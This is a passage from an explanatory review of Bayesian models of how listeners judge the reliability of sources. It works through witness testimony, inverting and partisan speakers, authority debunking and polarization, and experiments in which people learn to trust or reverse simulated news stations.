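Parameter recovery sometimes fails no matter how much data the analyst simulates, because the parameters are not identifiable, meaning that different values predict exactly the same data. In Barnett and colleagues' model, one parameter sets how strongly the speaker wants to persuade, and another sets how reliably she picks her best option. Only the product of the two affects what she does in their task, so a strongly biased but careless speaker looks the same as a mildly biased but careful one. Barnett and colleagues therefore fixed the reliability parameter at 1.

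A similar problem arises with speaker types. Suppose a speaker has a probability of 0.8 of being honest and 0.2 of being inverting, and that honest speakers are right 90% of the time and inverting speakers 10%. Her chance of being right is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. A single honest type with an accuracy of 74% gives the same probability of every message in every state of the world. To distinguish the two accounts, listeners need at least two checked messages from the same speaker, because one message from each speaker is not enough however many speakers they hear.

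| Two messages from one speaker | Honest 0.8, inverting 0.2 | One type, 74% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Both wrong | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Under the mixture, a speaker tends to keep being right or keep being wrong. If her first message proves false, the next one has a 0.35 probability of being true, so the listener should lean towards the opposite. Under the single-type account, that probability is still 0.74. These results assume that the speaker keeps her type and that her errors are otherwise independent.

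Repeated reports help the listener less when they are not checked. If the speaker reports twice on the same claim, her reports agree 82% of the time under the mixture and 62% under the single type, so repetition can distinguish those two accounts. But if the weights are exchanged, so that the speaker is probably inverting, her reports also agree 82% of the time. The listener can tell that she is consistent but not whether she is consistently right. Label switching is therefore a problem for the listener too. Schulz and colleagues make the general point that learning a source's quality requires some feedback or outside knowledge.

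### A speaker weight inside a population

In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) adapted the simple trials to test whether listeners adjust for how clever the speaker is. They told some participants that the messages came from an adult and others that they came from a four-year-old. For example, the message might be "red" when the screen showed a red square and a red triangle and there was no word available for "square". Participants divided 100 points between the possible objects.

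The model's weight, $\lambda$, is the listener's probability that the speaker reasons about which message is clearest. With probability $1-\lambda$ she picks any true message at random. It is a speaker weight, although both types of speaker are honest and differ only in skill. A speaker who means the square has to say "red". One who means the triangle says "red" only if she is choosing at random, and then only half the time. If the two objects are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

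$$P(\text{square} \mid \text{"red"}) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\lambda)} = \frac{2}{3-\lambda}$$

The result runs from 2/3, for a listener sure that the speaker chooses at random, to 1, for a listener sure that she reasons.

In the larger of two experiments, with 80 participants per group, the average rating for the target was 70.7 when the speaker was an adult and 62.2 when she was a child. The difference is in the expected direction, but the child average is below 66.7, the lowest value the formula can give. Solving for $\lambda$ gives 0.17 for the adult and an impossible −0.22 for the child. A model in which every participant uses this rule therefore cannot be right, whatever participants believe about children.

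The individual answers explain the low average. Many participants in both groups gave the two red objects about 50 points each, as a literal listener would, and over 40% of each group described their choice as a guess. Mayn and colleagues also simulated participants who all used one strategy, with the mean and spread of the real group, which is in effect a predictive check on a one-type model. The real participants were more sharply divided than the simulated ones. Among participants who explained the inference correctly, the average rating was 85.2 for the adult and 76 for the child, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of roughly 0.65 and 0.37, respectively. A model of these data therefore needs both kinds of weight, a population weight for the share of people who reason about the speaker at all and a speaker weight for what those people believe about her.

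Even these values of $\lambda$ depend on participants doing the arithmetic that the model assumes. One participant allowed a 25% chance that the child had gone by colour alone, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.75. By Bayes' rule, the target should then get a rating of 89. But participants who wrote such explanations tended to give the competing object as many points as the percentage they named, which here would leave 75 for the target. An analyst who applied the formula to a rating of 75 would infer a $\lambda$ of 0.33 and conclude that the participant had much less confidence in the child than the explanation stated.

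A rating of 50 is also ambiguous when the speaker is a child. It may come from a literal listener, or from someone who thinks the child chooses at random but does not realise that the answer should then be 67. In a related study, people who were told that the sender was a simple computer program also answered 50. Mayn and colleagues think it more likely that people reason less deeply when they hear from a child, so that more of them respond as literal listeners. Both explanations predict a rating of 50, so they cannot be distinguished from the ratings alone.

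## A single report that cannot be checked: witnesses and authorities

A witness may report something that nobody else saw and that no record will confirm. The listener has only the claim and his own view of how likely it was beforehand. He can still learn something about the witness, because people who don't know what happened make implausible claims more often than people who do.

### A witness who knows or guesses

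Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, use a model with two types of witness. A reliable witness always reports the truth. An unreliable one is a random speaker, who says yes with a fixed probability $a$. Write $p$ for the claim's prior probability and $r$ for the listener's trust, meaning his speaker weight on the reliable type. A yes comes either from a reliable witness to a true claim, with probability $pr$, or from a guesser, with probability $a(1-r)$. Bayes' rule then gives:

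$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{pr}{pr + a(1-r)}$$

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{pr + p\,a(1-r)}{pr + a(1-r)}$$

Suppose the claim has a prior of 0.1, trust is 0.5, and guessers say yes half the time. Of 200 witnesses, the 100 reliable ones give 10 yeses and the 100 guessers give 50. Ten of the 60 yeses come from reliable witnesses, so trust falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Fifteen of the 60 are for true claims, 10 from reliable witnesses and 5 from guessers who happen to be right, so belief in the claim rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Belief rises because a yes is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, while trust falls because a guesser is five times as likely as a reliable witness to say yes to this claim.

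A second witness, who has not spoken to the first and whom the listener trusts equally, also says yes. Each independent yes triples the odds on the claim, which start at 1 to 9, rise to 1 to 3 after the first witness, and reach even after the second. The second yes also restores some of the trust that the first witness lost, since the first now looks more likely to have been right.

| Independent witnesses who say yes | Belief in the claim | Trust in each of them |
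|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Trust in each witness stays below two thirds no matter how many agree, because a guesser would say yes to a true claim half the time. If the second witness is only repeating what she heard from the first, belief in the claim stays at 0.25.

People seem to reason roughly this way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model with independent sources and with sources that shared a background, and found evidence that it describes how people revise their view of a source after an unlikely claim. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) also found that people revise their belief in a claim and their opinion of its source together.

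### Which unlikely claims count against a witness

A low prior alone does not reduce trust in a witness. Trust falls only if the claim's prior is lower than the rate at which guessers would make it. The philosopher Robert Fogelin, writing about reports of miracles, argued that improbability alone can discredit a witness, however honest she seems. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, answers with a fair lottery of 100 tickets. A witness who has a 75% chance of speaking truly announces that ticket 1 has won. If she is speaking falsely, she is equally likely to name any of the 99 losing tickets. Her report raises the probability that ticket 1 won from 0.01 to 0.75, and the probability that she spoke truly stays at 0.75. She had to name some ticket, and all the tickets were equally improbable.

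A second witness, equally reliable and unaware of the first, then says that ticket 2 won. Before she speaks, ticket 1 has a probability of 0.75 and ticket 2 only 1 in 396, so her report does lower the probability that she spoke truly, from 0.75 to 0.43. The probability that the first witness spoke truly falls by the same amount. But the second report raises the probability of ticket 2 from 1 in 396 to 0.43. If she had named ticket 1 instead, its probability would have risen to 0.999.

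McGrew concludes that a claim harms a witness's credibility when it is improbable by type, meaning less probable than the other things she might have said. A neighbour walking an elephant named Daisy is improbable by type, whereas a neighbour walking a collie named Daisy is improbable only because the description is so specific. McGrew considers miracles improbable by type, so the lottery example does not fully defend the credibility of people who report them, although their reports can still make the miracles more probable.

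Agreement between witnesses also raises belief more when the claim is specific. Bovens and Hartmann's chapter is about what they call "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses inspire more confidence when their story is less plausible. Their model produces this effect when witnesses who are guessing are unlikely to pick the odd story. Suppose each witness names one of two equally likely suspects, and trust in each witness is 0.5. Belief in the named suspect's guilt is 0.75 after one witness and 0.90 after two agree. With 100 equally likely suspects, it is only 0.505 after one witness but 0.99 after two agree, because two guessers would seldom pick the same person.

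McGrew mainly objects that neither of the model's types resembles a real witness. Hardly anyone is perfectly reliable, so a realistic weight on that type would be close to zero. An imperfect witness's report usually depends on the truth in some way, even if she has poor eyesight or is lying. Motives are also hard to represent with a single guessing rate. In another of McGrew's examples, the announcer's brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her. If another ticket wins, she has a 75% chance of speaking truly, and when she speaks falsely, she names his ticket 40% of the time. If she announces ticket 1, the probability that she is telling the truth falls from 0.75 to 0.08. If she announces ticket 2, the probability that ticket 2 won rises from 0.01 to 0.83.

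### Judging a source by what one already believes

If a listener judges sources by how plausible their claims are, and he is wrong about what is plausible, he will distrust the people who could correct him. Suppose the claims to which he gives a probability of 0.1 are in fact true half the time. When a witness says yes to one of these claims, the probability that she is reliable is 0.5 and the probability that the claim is true is 0.75, but he puts them at 0.17 and 0.25. If she says no, his trust in her rises to 0.64, when it should stay at 0.5. His distrust also affects how he judges her on other subjects. If a witness he now trusts at 0.17 says yes to a new claim with even odds, he gives the claim a probability of 0.58, whereas he would have given it 0.75 had he kept his original trust of 0.5.

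Too little trust can have a similar effect even if the listener is right about how often such claims are true. Suppose one claim in ten is true and every witness is reliable, but the listener starts with a trust of 0.5. One time in ten he hears a yes, which raises his belief from 0.1 to 0.25. The other nine times he hears a no, which lowers it to 0.04. His belief then averages 0.06, so accurate testimony has on average made him surer of what he already thought. Noor and Yang prove that this happens to listeners with strong enough opinions whenever the source is more accurate, for both true and false claims, than the alternative they have in mind.

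Judging a source by the plausibility of its claim is defensible because plausibility is evidence about the source. If the listener's prior of 0.1 is right, only one yes in six comes from a reliable witness. If he kept his trust at 0.5 after hearing the claim, he would believe it with probability 0.55, although only a quarter of such claims are true. He can still be persuaded, since three independent witnesses who all said yes would raise his belief from 0.1 to 0.75. But trust based on plausibility can be no better calibrated than the beliefs used to judge plausibility. Those beliefs are most likely to become entrenched when he keeps hearing from the same source or carries his distrust of one witness over to the next.

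A liar can also exploit the practice by saying what the listener already believes. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), simulated agents talk about how honest the others are, and detect lies largely by comparing each statement with their own opinion. Liars therefore track what each victim thinks and repeat it back, slightly altered. The simulations produce echo chambers and frozen group opinions, although Enßlin and colleagues caution that some of the game's effects may come from their choice of rules.

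Other simulations measure what a listener gains by revising trust in this way. Each listener heard ten reports from one source, all about the same claim, and was scored by the squared distance between its final belief and the truth. The source's chance of being right and the share of claims that were true each varied from 0 to 1, with 1,000 runs for each combination. One listener used Bovens and Hartmann's two types. Another followed a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, which spreads the listener's belief over every possible accuracy from always right to always wrong. A third kept a fixed trust of about two thirds, and a fourth knew the source's true accuracy.

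When the listeners started with no opinion about the claim, the two that revised their trust were hardly more accurate than the one that never did. None of the three could handle a source that was usually wrong. Olsson's listener can represent such a source, but it started with mild trust, and ten consistent falsehoods look the same to it as ten consistent truths. Starting neutral would not have helped, because a source with an expected accuracy of one half provides no information about the claim.

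Knowing what share of claims were true helped Olsson's listener estimate the source's accuracy, especially when nearly all claims were true or nearly all were false. Its beliefs about the claims improved much less. At those extremes it relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports, and with very accurate sources it did worse than without that information.

These results apply to simulated listeners who took a shortcut, carrying forward their new belief and their new trust after each report as two separate numbers. But a report also links the two. After the first yes in the worked example, the witness is certainly a guesser if the claim is false, and has a two in three chance of being reliable if it is true. Assume that a guesser answers at random each time. If the same witness is asked again and repeats her yes, a listener who remembers the link moves to a belief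 of 0.36 and a trust of 0.29, because a guesser might well have changed her answer. With the shortcut, belief reaches only 0.32, and trust falls to 0.09 because the listener counts the same implausible claim against her twice. If she had changed her answer to no, a listener who remembers the link would know that she was guessing and return to a belief of 0.10. The simulations show that the shortcut improves little on fixed trust, but they did not test exact updating, which requires the listener to remember every report.

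### One message, a divided audience

So far the listener's belief has always moved toward the report, but if the speaker might be an inverting type, two listeners can hear the same message and move in opposite directions. Suppose an honest speaker is right 90% of the time and an inverting speaker is wrong 90% of the time. Two listeners give the claim a probability of 0.5, but one puts a weight of 0.8 on honesty and the other 0.2. The first expects the speaker to be right with probability 0.74, as in the earlier example with the same types, and the second with probability 0.26. When she says yes, the first listener's probability for the claim rises to 0.74 and the second's falls to 0.26.

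Both listeners have reasoned correctly. Because the claim started at even odds, hearing it leaves their weights on the speaker's honesty at 0.8 and 0.2. Her next statement on a new topic will divide them in the same way, unless they first learn whether she was right about this one.

A speaker who might be a partisan cannot cause this reversal. If the alternative to honesty is someone who always says yes, and $w$ is the weight on honesty, the probabilities of a yes are:

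$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{true}) = 0.9w + (1-w)$$

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{false}) = 0.1w + (1-w)$$

The first exceeds the second by $0.8w$, which is never negative. A listener moves at least slightly towards the claim unless he is certain that the speaker is a partisan, in which case his belief does not change.

| Alternative to an honest speaker | Belief after a yes, weight on honesty 0.8 | Belief after a yes, weight on honesty 0.2 |
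|---|---|---|
| Inverting, right 10% of the time | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Random, says yes half the time | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Partisan, always says yes | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The listeners end up with different beliefs in every row, but only the inverting speaker moves their beliefs in opposite directions. People who react to a broadcast by believing the reverse must therefore think the message is more likely to be sent if it is false than if it is true. Suspecting the broadcaster of bias is not enough to explain their reaction.

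Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, explore when, in general, Bayesian listeners polarize because they began with different views of their sources. Young, Madsen and De-Wit (2025), in *Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence*, present experimental evidence that people can also polarize because they disagree about how the sources are related. In the witness example, a listener who thinks the second witness is independent moves to 0.50, while one who thinks she is echoing the first stays at 0.25.

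### Authorities who debunk a claim

An audience may instead agree about the speaker and disagree about the claim. Suppose two listeners both give a witness a trust of 0.5 in Bovens and Hartmann's model, where guessers say yes half the time. The first listener gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2. When the witness says that the claim is false, these probabilities fall to 0.57 and 0.08, so the gap between them narrows from 0.60 to 0.49. But the first listener's trust in her drops to 0.29, while the second's rises to 0.62. This difference in trust can make them disagree about a new claim to which both had given a probability of 0.5. If she denies that claim too, the first listener's probability for it falls to 0.36 and the second's to 0.19.

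Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe (2024), in *How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization*, study this process with a richer model of the speaker. An authority, such as an election monitor, chooses whether to debunk a claim or stay silent. Observers assume that she has an accuracy motive $A$, between 0 and 1, which measures how much she cares about accepting truths and rejecting falsehoods. She also has a bias $B$, between −0.5 and 0.5, which is positive if she favours the side making the claim and negative if she opposes it. If the claim has a probability $L$ of being true, the utilities that Radkani and colleagues assign to the two choices give:

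$$P(\text{debunk}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10\,[A(1-2L) - B]}}$$

An unbiased authority with an accuracy motive of 0.8 debunks a claim 99% of the time if its probability of being true is 0.2, and about 1% of the time if it is 0.8, so observers can learn a lot from her decision. An authority with an accuracy motive of 0.2 and a bias of −0.3 debunks the same two claims 99% and 86% of the time, so observers learn almost nothing from hers. Observers don't know which kind of authority they face, and use each debunking to revise their beliefs about $L$, $A$ and $B$ together.

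In each simulation, two groups watched the authority debunk five claims from the same side of a dispute. One group initially gave these claims an average probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, but both started with the same opinion of the authority. Radkani and colleagues ran 243 versions, one for each combination of five settings with three levels each: certainty about the topic, expected accuracy motive, certainty about that motive, expected bias, and certainty about that bias.

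In a minority of the versions, the groups converged. Disagreement shrank most when the groups were unsure about the topic and confident that the authority cared about accuracy. It also helped if they thought she was impartial, or biased towards the side she was debunking, since a correction against her own side is hard to explain as bias. But if they were unsure of that bias, the believers soon decided that she had been biased against them all along.

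More often the disagreement persisted. Groups that were certain about the topic kept their views and attributed the debunking to the authority's motives. If they were unsure about her, the believers came to see her as biased and careless about the truth, while the sceptics came to see her as committed to it. When both groups doubted from the start that she wanted to be accurate, the disagreement lasted no matter how uncertain they were about the topic. In a few versions it grew, because the sceptics lowered their belief further than the believers did.

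To see whether polarization would spread, Radkani and colleagues had the same authority debunk five claims on a related topic, on which both groups began undecided. The final gap between the groups was as large as 0.3, half the original gap, but the median was only 0.08. Its size depended mostly on how much the groups' opinions of the authority had diverged during the first dispute. In some versions, however, the believers were still unsure enough about her motives that she persuaded them on the new topic and won back some of their trust.

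In one variation, the authority debunked one claim and did not comment on four others. Groups that had converged on rejecting the claims after five debunkings now converged on accepting them, because they took an accurate authority's silence as a sign that the other claims were true.

In the model, debunking never made anyone believe a claim more. This is because $A$ cannot be negative, so no authority is more likely to debunk a true claim than a false one. An authority can be partisan but not an inverting speaker. Radkani and colleagues suggest that debunking could backfire in the model if observers suspected some authorities of wanting to spread falsehoods.

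The 243 versions are a grid of possible starting points, not a sample of real audiences, so they cannot show how often debunking fails in practice. Radkani and colleagues adapted the model from one they had tested on how people interpret punishment, but they have not compared the new model with human judgments. The simulations also use a version of the shortcut described above. After each debunking, they summarise beliefs about the claim, the accuracy motive and the bias as three separate distributions, which drops the links between them. Exact updating might change how quickly the groups converge or how far their trust diverges.

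### Different reasons for the same distrust

Radkani and colleagues' observers separate an authority's bias from her indifference to the truth, but an outsider who sees only what a listener does may be unable to tell why he distrusts a source. Noor and Yang approach the problem through choices. A source comes with a stated account of how it produces its messages, for example that a witness always reports the truth. The listener ranks bets on the state of the world before and after a message. Noor and Yang assume that he maximises expected utility, and add five axioms:

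- Informational sure-thing principle: if he would prefer one bet to another under either of two accounts of the source, he still prefers it when a lottery with known odds decides which account applies. A bookmaker could otherwise take money from him without risk.
- Independence of irrelevant details: only the probabilities of the message he actually received matter, and the relative odds of two states depend only on its probability in those two states.
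- Homogeneity, introduced earlier: only the ratios of those probabilities matter.
- Consistency with the prior: making a message less informative moves him back towards what he believed before.
- Richness: different accounts of the source can change which bets he accepts, which rules out a listener who never learns.

A listener satisfies all five exactly when he applies Bayes' rule with complete trust in the stated account. One who gives up only Homogeneity behaves as if he were using the mixture described earlier, in which the probability of message $m$ in state $s$ is:

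$$\tau\,\sigma(m \mid s) + (1-\tau)\,\rho(m \mid s)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stated account, $\rho$ is an alternative account the listener has in mind, and $\tau$ is the trust parameter, above 0 and at most 1. Bovens and Hartmann's witness has this form, with $\sigma$ as the reliable type, $\rho$ as the guesser and $\tau$ as the initial trust. Noor and Yang show that when the alternative is uninformative, as a guesser is, the listener's beliefs never move further than they would with complete trust.

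The theorem requires $\tau$ and $\rho$ to stay the same whichever account the source gives of itself. This condition fails if the account affects the source's credibility, for instance if a witness arouses suspicion by claiming never to be wrong. When the condition holds, the listener's choices reveal the highest value of $\tau$ consistent with them and the corresponding alternative, but not where that alternative came from. Noor and Yang show that it may come from averaging several theories about the source, a suspicion that messages get garbled on the way, or a fear that the sender is strategic.

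Suppose three listeners each start with a probability of 0.1 for the witness's claim. The first thinks there is an even chance that she is guessing. The second gives her a 0.5 chance of being reliable, a 0.25 chance of being a partisan who always says yes, and a 0.25 chance of being one who always says no. The third is certain that she is reliable but believes the clerk records one in four of her answers wrongly. All three give a recorded yes a probability of 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false. They have the same trust parameter, 0.5, and a recorded yes raises their probability for the claim to 0.25. The parameter is therefore not the probability that the speaker is honest, which the third listener would put at 1.

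Their beliefs can come apart if someone asks the witness again and the clerk records a second yes.

| Reason for doubt | Belief after one yes | Belief after the same witness's second yes |
|---|---|---|
| She may be guessing | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| She may be a partisan for either side | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The clerk makes mistakes | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second yes mildly reassures the first listener, because a guesser might have changed her answer. The second listener learns nothing from it, because a partisan would always repeat hers. The third listener learns the most, because the clerk would have had to make the same mistake twice.

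## News stations that help, guess, invert or slant

A listener who later finds out which reports were true can learn things about a source that the reports alone would not show. Schulz and colleagues studied this kind of learning with a game set on an imaginary planet. On each trial, either a blue or a green policy was better, with equal probability, and participants judged which. They first saw a report from a news station, in which each of five experts endorsed one of the colours. They then set a slider anywhere from certainty in green to certainty in blue. A scoring rule determined their bonus and paid the most when they reported their true confidence.

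Two probabilities define a station. When blue is better, each expert endorses blue with probability $b$. When green is better, each endorses green with probability $g$. The experts choose independently, so the number of blue endorsements, $X$, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in five tosses of a weighted coin:

$$X \sim \begin{cases} \text{Binomial}(5,\, b) & \text{if blue is better} \\ \text{Binomial}(5,\, 1-g) & \text{if green is better} \end{cases}$$

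Each participant met four stations, one at a time and in random order. The instructions warned that stations might be uninformative or biased, but did not describe the four. The helpful station is an honest speaker who makes mistakes, the random one guesses, and the inverting one tends to endorse the worse policy. The slanted station is mildly partisan. Its experts nearly always support blue when blue is better, and split evenly when green is better.

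Participants saw 28 reports from a station and, after a short break, answered six probe trials without feedback. There was one trial for each possible split of the panel, from zero to five endorsements of blue. The table gives the probability that blue is better after each split, for a listener who already knows the station.

| Station | $b$ | $g$ | 0 blue | 1 blue | 2 blue | 3 blue | 4 blue | 5 blue |
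|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.75 | 0.75 | <0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.96 | >0.99 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inverting | 0.25 | 0.25 | >0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.04 | <0.01 |
| Slanted | 0.90 | 0.50 | <0.01 | <0.01 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

### The best response to a slanted station

A blue endorsement from the slanted station has a probability of 0.9 if blue is better and 0.5 if green is, so it multiplies the odds on blue by 1.8. A green endorsement has a probability of 0.1 if blue is better and 0.5 if green is, so it divides the odds by 5. The odds start even, and a panel with three blue and two green endorsements changes them to:

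$$\frac{1.8^3}{5^2} = \frac{5.83}{25} = 0.23$$

Odds of 0.23 correspond to a probability of 0.19. With four blue endorsements and one green, the odds are $1.8^4/5$, or 2.10, and the probability is 0.68. A narrow majority for blue is therefore good evidence for green, because this station would have supported blue more strongly if blue had been better. Schulz and colleagues compare the station to a right-wing American website that endorses a Republican only sheepishly.

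Schulz and colleagues summarise a person's answers to a station with the slope and intercept of a logistic curve. The slope is the change in the log odds on blue for each extra blue endorsement. The intercept is the log odds at 2.5 blue endorsements, where the panel would be evenly divided. For a listener who knows the stations, the slope is 2.20 for the helpful station, 0 for the random one and −2.20 for the inverting one. The slope for the slanted station is also 2.20, because replacing a green endorsement with a blue one multiplies the odds by 9, as it does for the helpful station. The slant changes only the intercept, which should be −2.55 for the slanted station and 0 for the others.

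A participant who misses the slant makes only about three extra mistakes in 28 trials. Someone who follows the slanted panel's majority picks the better policy 75% of the time, compared with 87% for someone who waits for four blue endorsements. Following the inverting station's majority is much worse. A participant who does so is right only 10% of the time, while one who reverses it is right 90% of the time, as often as someone following the helpful station.

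### Learning two numbers at once

The model's learner does not choose from a list of speaker types. He holds a probability distribution over all possible values of $b$ and $g$, and the sum over types in the mixture formula becomes an integral:

$$P(s \mid X) \propto P(s) \iint p(b, g)\, P(X \mid s, b, g)\, db\, dg$$

In the first experiment, participants learned after every answer which policy was better. The learner can then describe his uncertainty about $b$ by a Beta distribution, which works like a tally of past endorsements. If blue was better, he adds the panel's votes to the tally:

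$$\alpha_b \leftarrow \alpha_b + X, \qquad \beta_b \leftarrow \beta_b + (5 - X)$$

If green was better, he leaves this tally unchanged and adds the votes to a separate one for $g$. Suppose he begins with a flat Beta(1,1) prior, blue is better, and four of the five experts say so. His distribution for $b$ becomes Beta(5,2), with a mean of 0.71. He learns quickly at first and slowly later, because the first panel makes up 5/7 of the updated tally, while the fourteenth panel from trials where blue was better would make up only 5/72.

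The listener can learn the slant from a block of 28 trials. Suppose blue is better on half of them and the slanted experts vote exactly as often as expected for each colour. He then ends with Beta(64,8) for $b$ and Beta(36,36) for $g$, and would give blue a probability of 0.23 after three blue endorsements and 0.67 after four. These are close to the 0.19 and 0.68 that a listener who knew the slant from the start would give.

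A learner who doesn't assume types is flexible but can learn more slowly. Suppose a station gives one blue and four green endorsements on each of three trials when blue is better, then gives the same split on a fourth trial, where the answer is unknown. A listener who knew the four types of station and first thought them equally likely would be almost sure that this one inverts, and would give blue a 0.94 probability of being better. The learner with flat priors gives it only 0.68. He has learned how the experts vote when blue is better, but in his model he can't infer from this how they vote when green is better.

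In the second experiment, participants never learned the truth. After their first answer they saw a second panel of five, the Independent Council, and could revise it. They knew that each council member was right 75% of the time. Writing $Y$ for the number of council members who endorse blue, the learner weighs both possibilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}(b,g) \propto p(b,g)\,\big[\text{Bin}(X; b)\,\text{Bin}(Y; 0.75) + \text{Bin}(X; 1-g)\,\text{Bin}(Y; 0.25)\big]$$

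Here $\text{Bin}(X; b)$ is the probability of $X$ blue endorsements out of five when each has probability $b$. The same votes count towards $b$ if blue was better and towards $g$ if green was, so the learner can no longer keep a separate tally for each and has to track every combination of $b$ and $g$.

A listener could learn some things about a station even without the council. The helpful station's experts are unanimous on 24% of trials and the random station's on 6%, so frequent agreement suggests that the experts know something. About 70% of the slanted station's endorsements are for blue, although each policy is better half the time. But the inverting station's experts are unanimous as often as the helpful station's, so the rate of agreement can't distinguish those two stations, which is the label-switching problem again.

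When feedback is noisy, a learner who already trusts a station can also keep trusting it by mistake. Suppose he believes each of the station's five experts is right 68% of the time. All five endorse blue, but the council votes three to two for green. He gives blue a 0.94 probability of being better, so he counts the trial mostly as a success for the station. A learner who thought the experts were guessing would give blue a probability of only 0.25.

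### What participants learned

Schulz and colleagues ran the first experiment with 123 American adults and the second with 111 others. The next table gives the average slopes and intercepts for each group over the 28 learning trials, beside those of a listener who knows the stations. The averages include the early trials, before anyone could have known what a station was like.

| Station | Slope, known station | Slope, truth shown | Slope, council only | Intercept, known station | Intercept, truth shown | Intercept, council only |
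|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 2.20 | 1.95 | 1.28 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Inverting | −2.20 | −0.66 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Slanted | 2.20 | 1.31 | 1.17 | −2.55 | −0.23 | −0.05 |

When participants saw the truth, they learned to reverse the inverting station's reports. In the first seven trials, their accuracy with this station was at chance and their slope was close to zero. By the end of the block, they were almost as accurate with it as with the helpful station. On the probe trials, their average slope for it was clearly negative.

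They never fully learned to ignore the random station. Its slope declined during the block but was still above zero on the probe trials. More experience might have corrected this, but a related experiment suggests that people find it hard to disregard noise even when they know how unreliable a source is. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) had people choose between slot machines and hear the results from computer agents. People were told how often each agent told the truth. In the main experiment, they were still more likely to repeat a choice after an agent that was truthful half the time reported a win. The instructions did not point out that such reports were no better than a coin toss, which some people may have missed.

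Participants had the most trouble with the slanted station. When the truth was shown, their average intercept for it on the probe trials was below zero, as it should be, but far too close to zero. After three blue endorsements, they were on average almost undecided. The right answer was 0.19, and someone who mistook the station for the helpful one would have said 0.75. Only a few participants learned the slant, and most people's intercepts stayed within the range seen for the other three stations, so the average does not describe a typical participant.

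Participants did worse when they had only the council to go on. In the first half of the block they followed the inverting station and scored below chance. In the second half they merely ignored it, although their average slope on the probe trials was slightly negative. Their intercept for the slanted station was no longer distinguishable from zero. Schulz and colleagues conclude that people need clear feedback to learn which way a source leans.

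The noisier feedback does not fully explain this decline. Schulz and colleagues ran their learner with flat priors and no fitted parameters to see how much could be learned from the evidence. It reached high accuracy by about the middle of a block and did almost as well with the council as with the truth. The council therefore supplied most of the necessary information, but participants had difficulty using it. They fell short of the learner in both experiments. When the truth was shown, their average slopes on the probe trials were close to the learner's, but individuals varied widely and many were inaccurate. Some still believed the random station, and others ignored the inverting one.

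### Starting out trusting

The fitted model has nine parameters for each participant, all shared across the four stations. Four set the priors for $b$ and $g$, one stretches or shrinks the reported confidence, and one sets the noise in the answers. In the first experiment, the other three control forgetting and the speed of learning from votes that proved right and from votes that proved wrong. In the second, they control how far beliefs drift between trials and where they drift to.

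Averaged over $b$ and $g$, the fitted priors had a mean of 0.60 in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second. A flat prior has a mean of 0.50, so participants expected a new station to be more helpful than not. This explains why they at first believed the random and inverting stations. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people rely more on their expectations when learning is harder, which would account for the higher mean in the second experiment.

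Such a prior fits an inverting station poorly, but it was reasonable for the game as a whole. The average of $b$ and $g$ over the four stations is 0.55, so a participant who knew all four in advance would also have leaned towards trust. The case for initial trust is stronger outside the laboratory, since most of the information people meet is true. However, Schulz and colleagues note that the prior may partly reflect an inclination to side with a majority, since every report was a vote by five experts.

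The first experiment gave no sign of the common claim that trust is hard to build and easy to lose. The ratio of learning in a station's favour to learning against it averaged 1.09, which was not significantly different from 1. Schulz and colleagues think the asymmetry may apply to dealings with other people and not to learning about sources in general.

### What the fitted model misses

To check the model, Schulz and colleagues used each participant's fitted parameters to predict that person's answers, then fitted the same logistic curves to the predicted and real answers. This is in effect a posterior predictive check, except that they fitted the parameters by maximum likelihood and so had no posterior to sample from. On the probe trials, the predicted and real slopes correlated at 0.92 in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. The intercepts correlated at 0.36 and 0.17, respectively.

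The correlation of 0.92 is weaker support than it looks. It combines all four stations, so part of it comes from the large difference between the helpful and inverting stations, which any reasonable learning model would reproduce. Schulz and colleagues also fitted the model to the same probe answers, so the correlation does not show how well the model would predict new ones.

The low correlation for intercepts is more informative, because the slant appears only in the intercepts. It appeared sooner and more strongly in the fitted learner than in participants. Adjusting nine parameters per person did not remove this difference, which suggests that the form of the model is wrong for many people. The learner always keeps separate records for blue and green, but a person who tracks only how often each station's experts are right cannot represent a slant.

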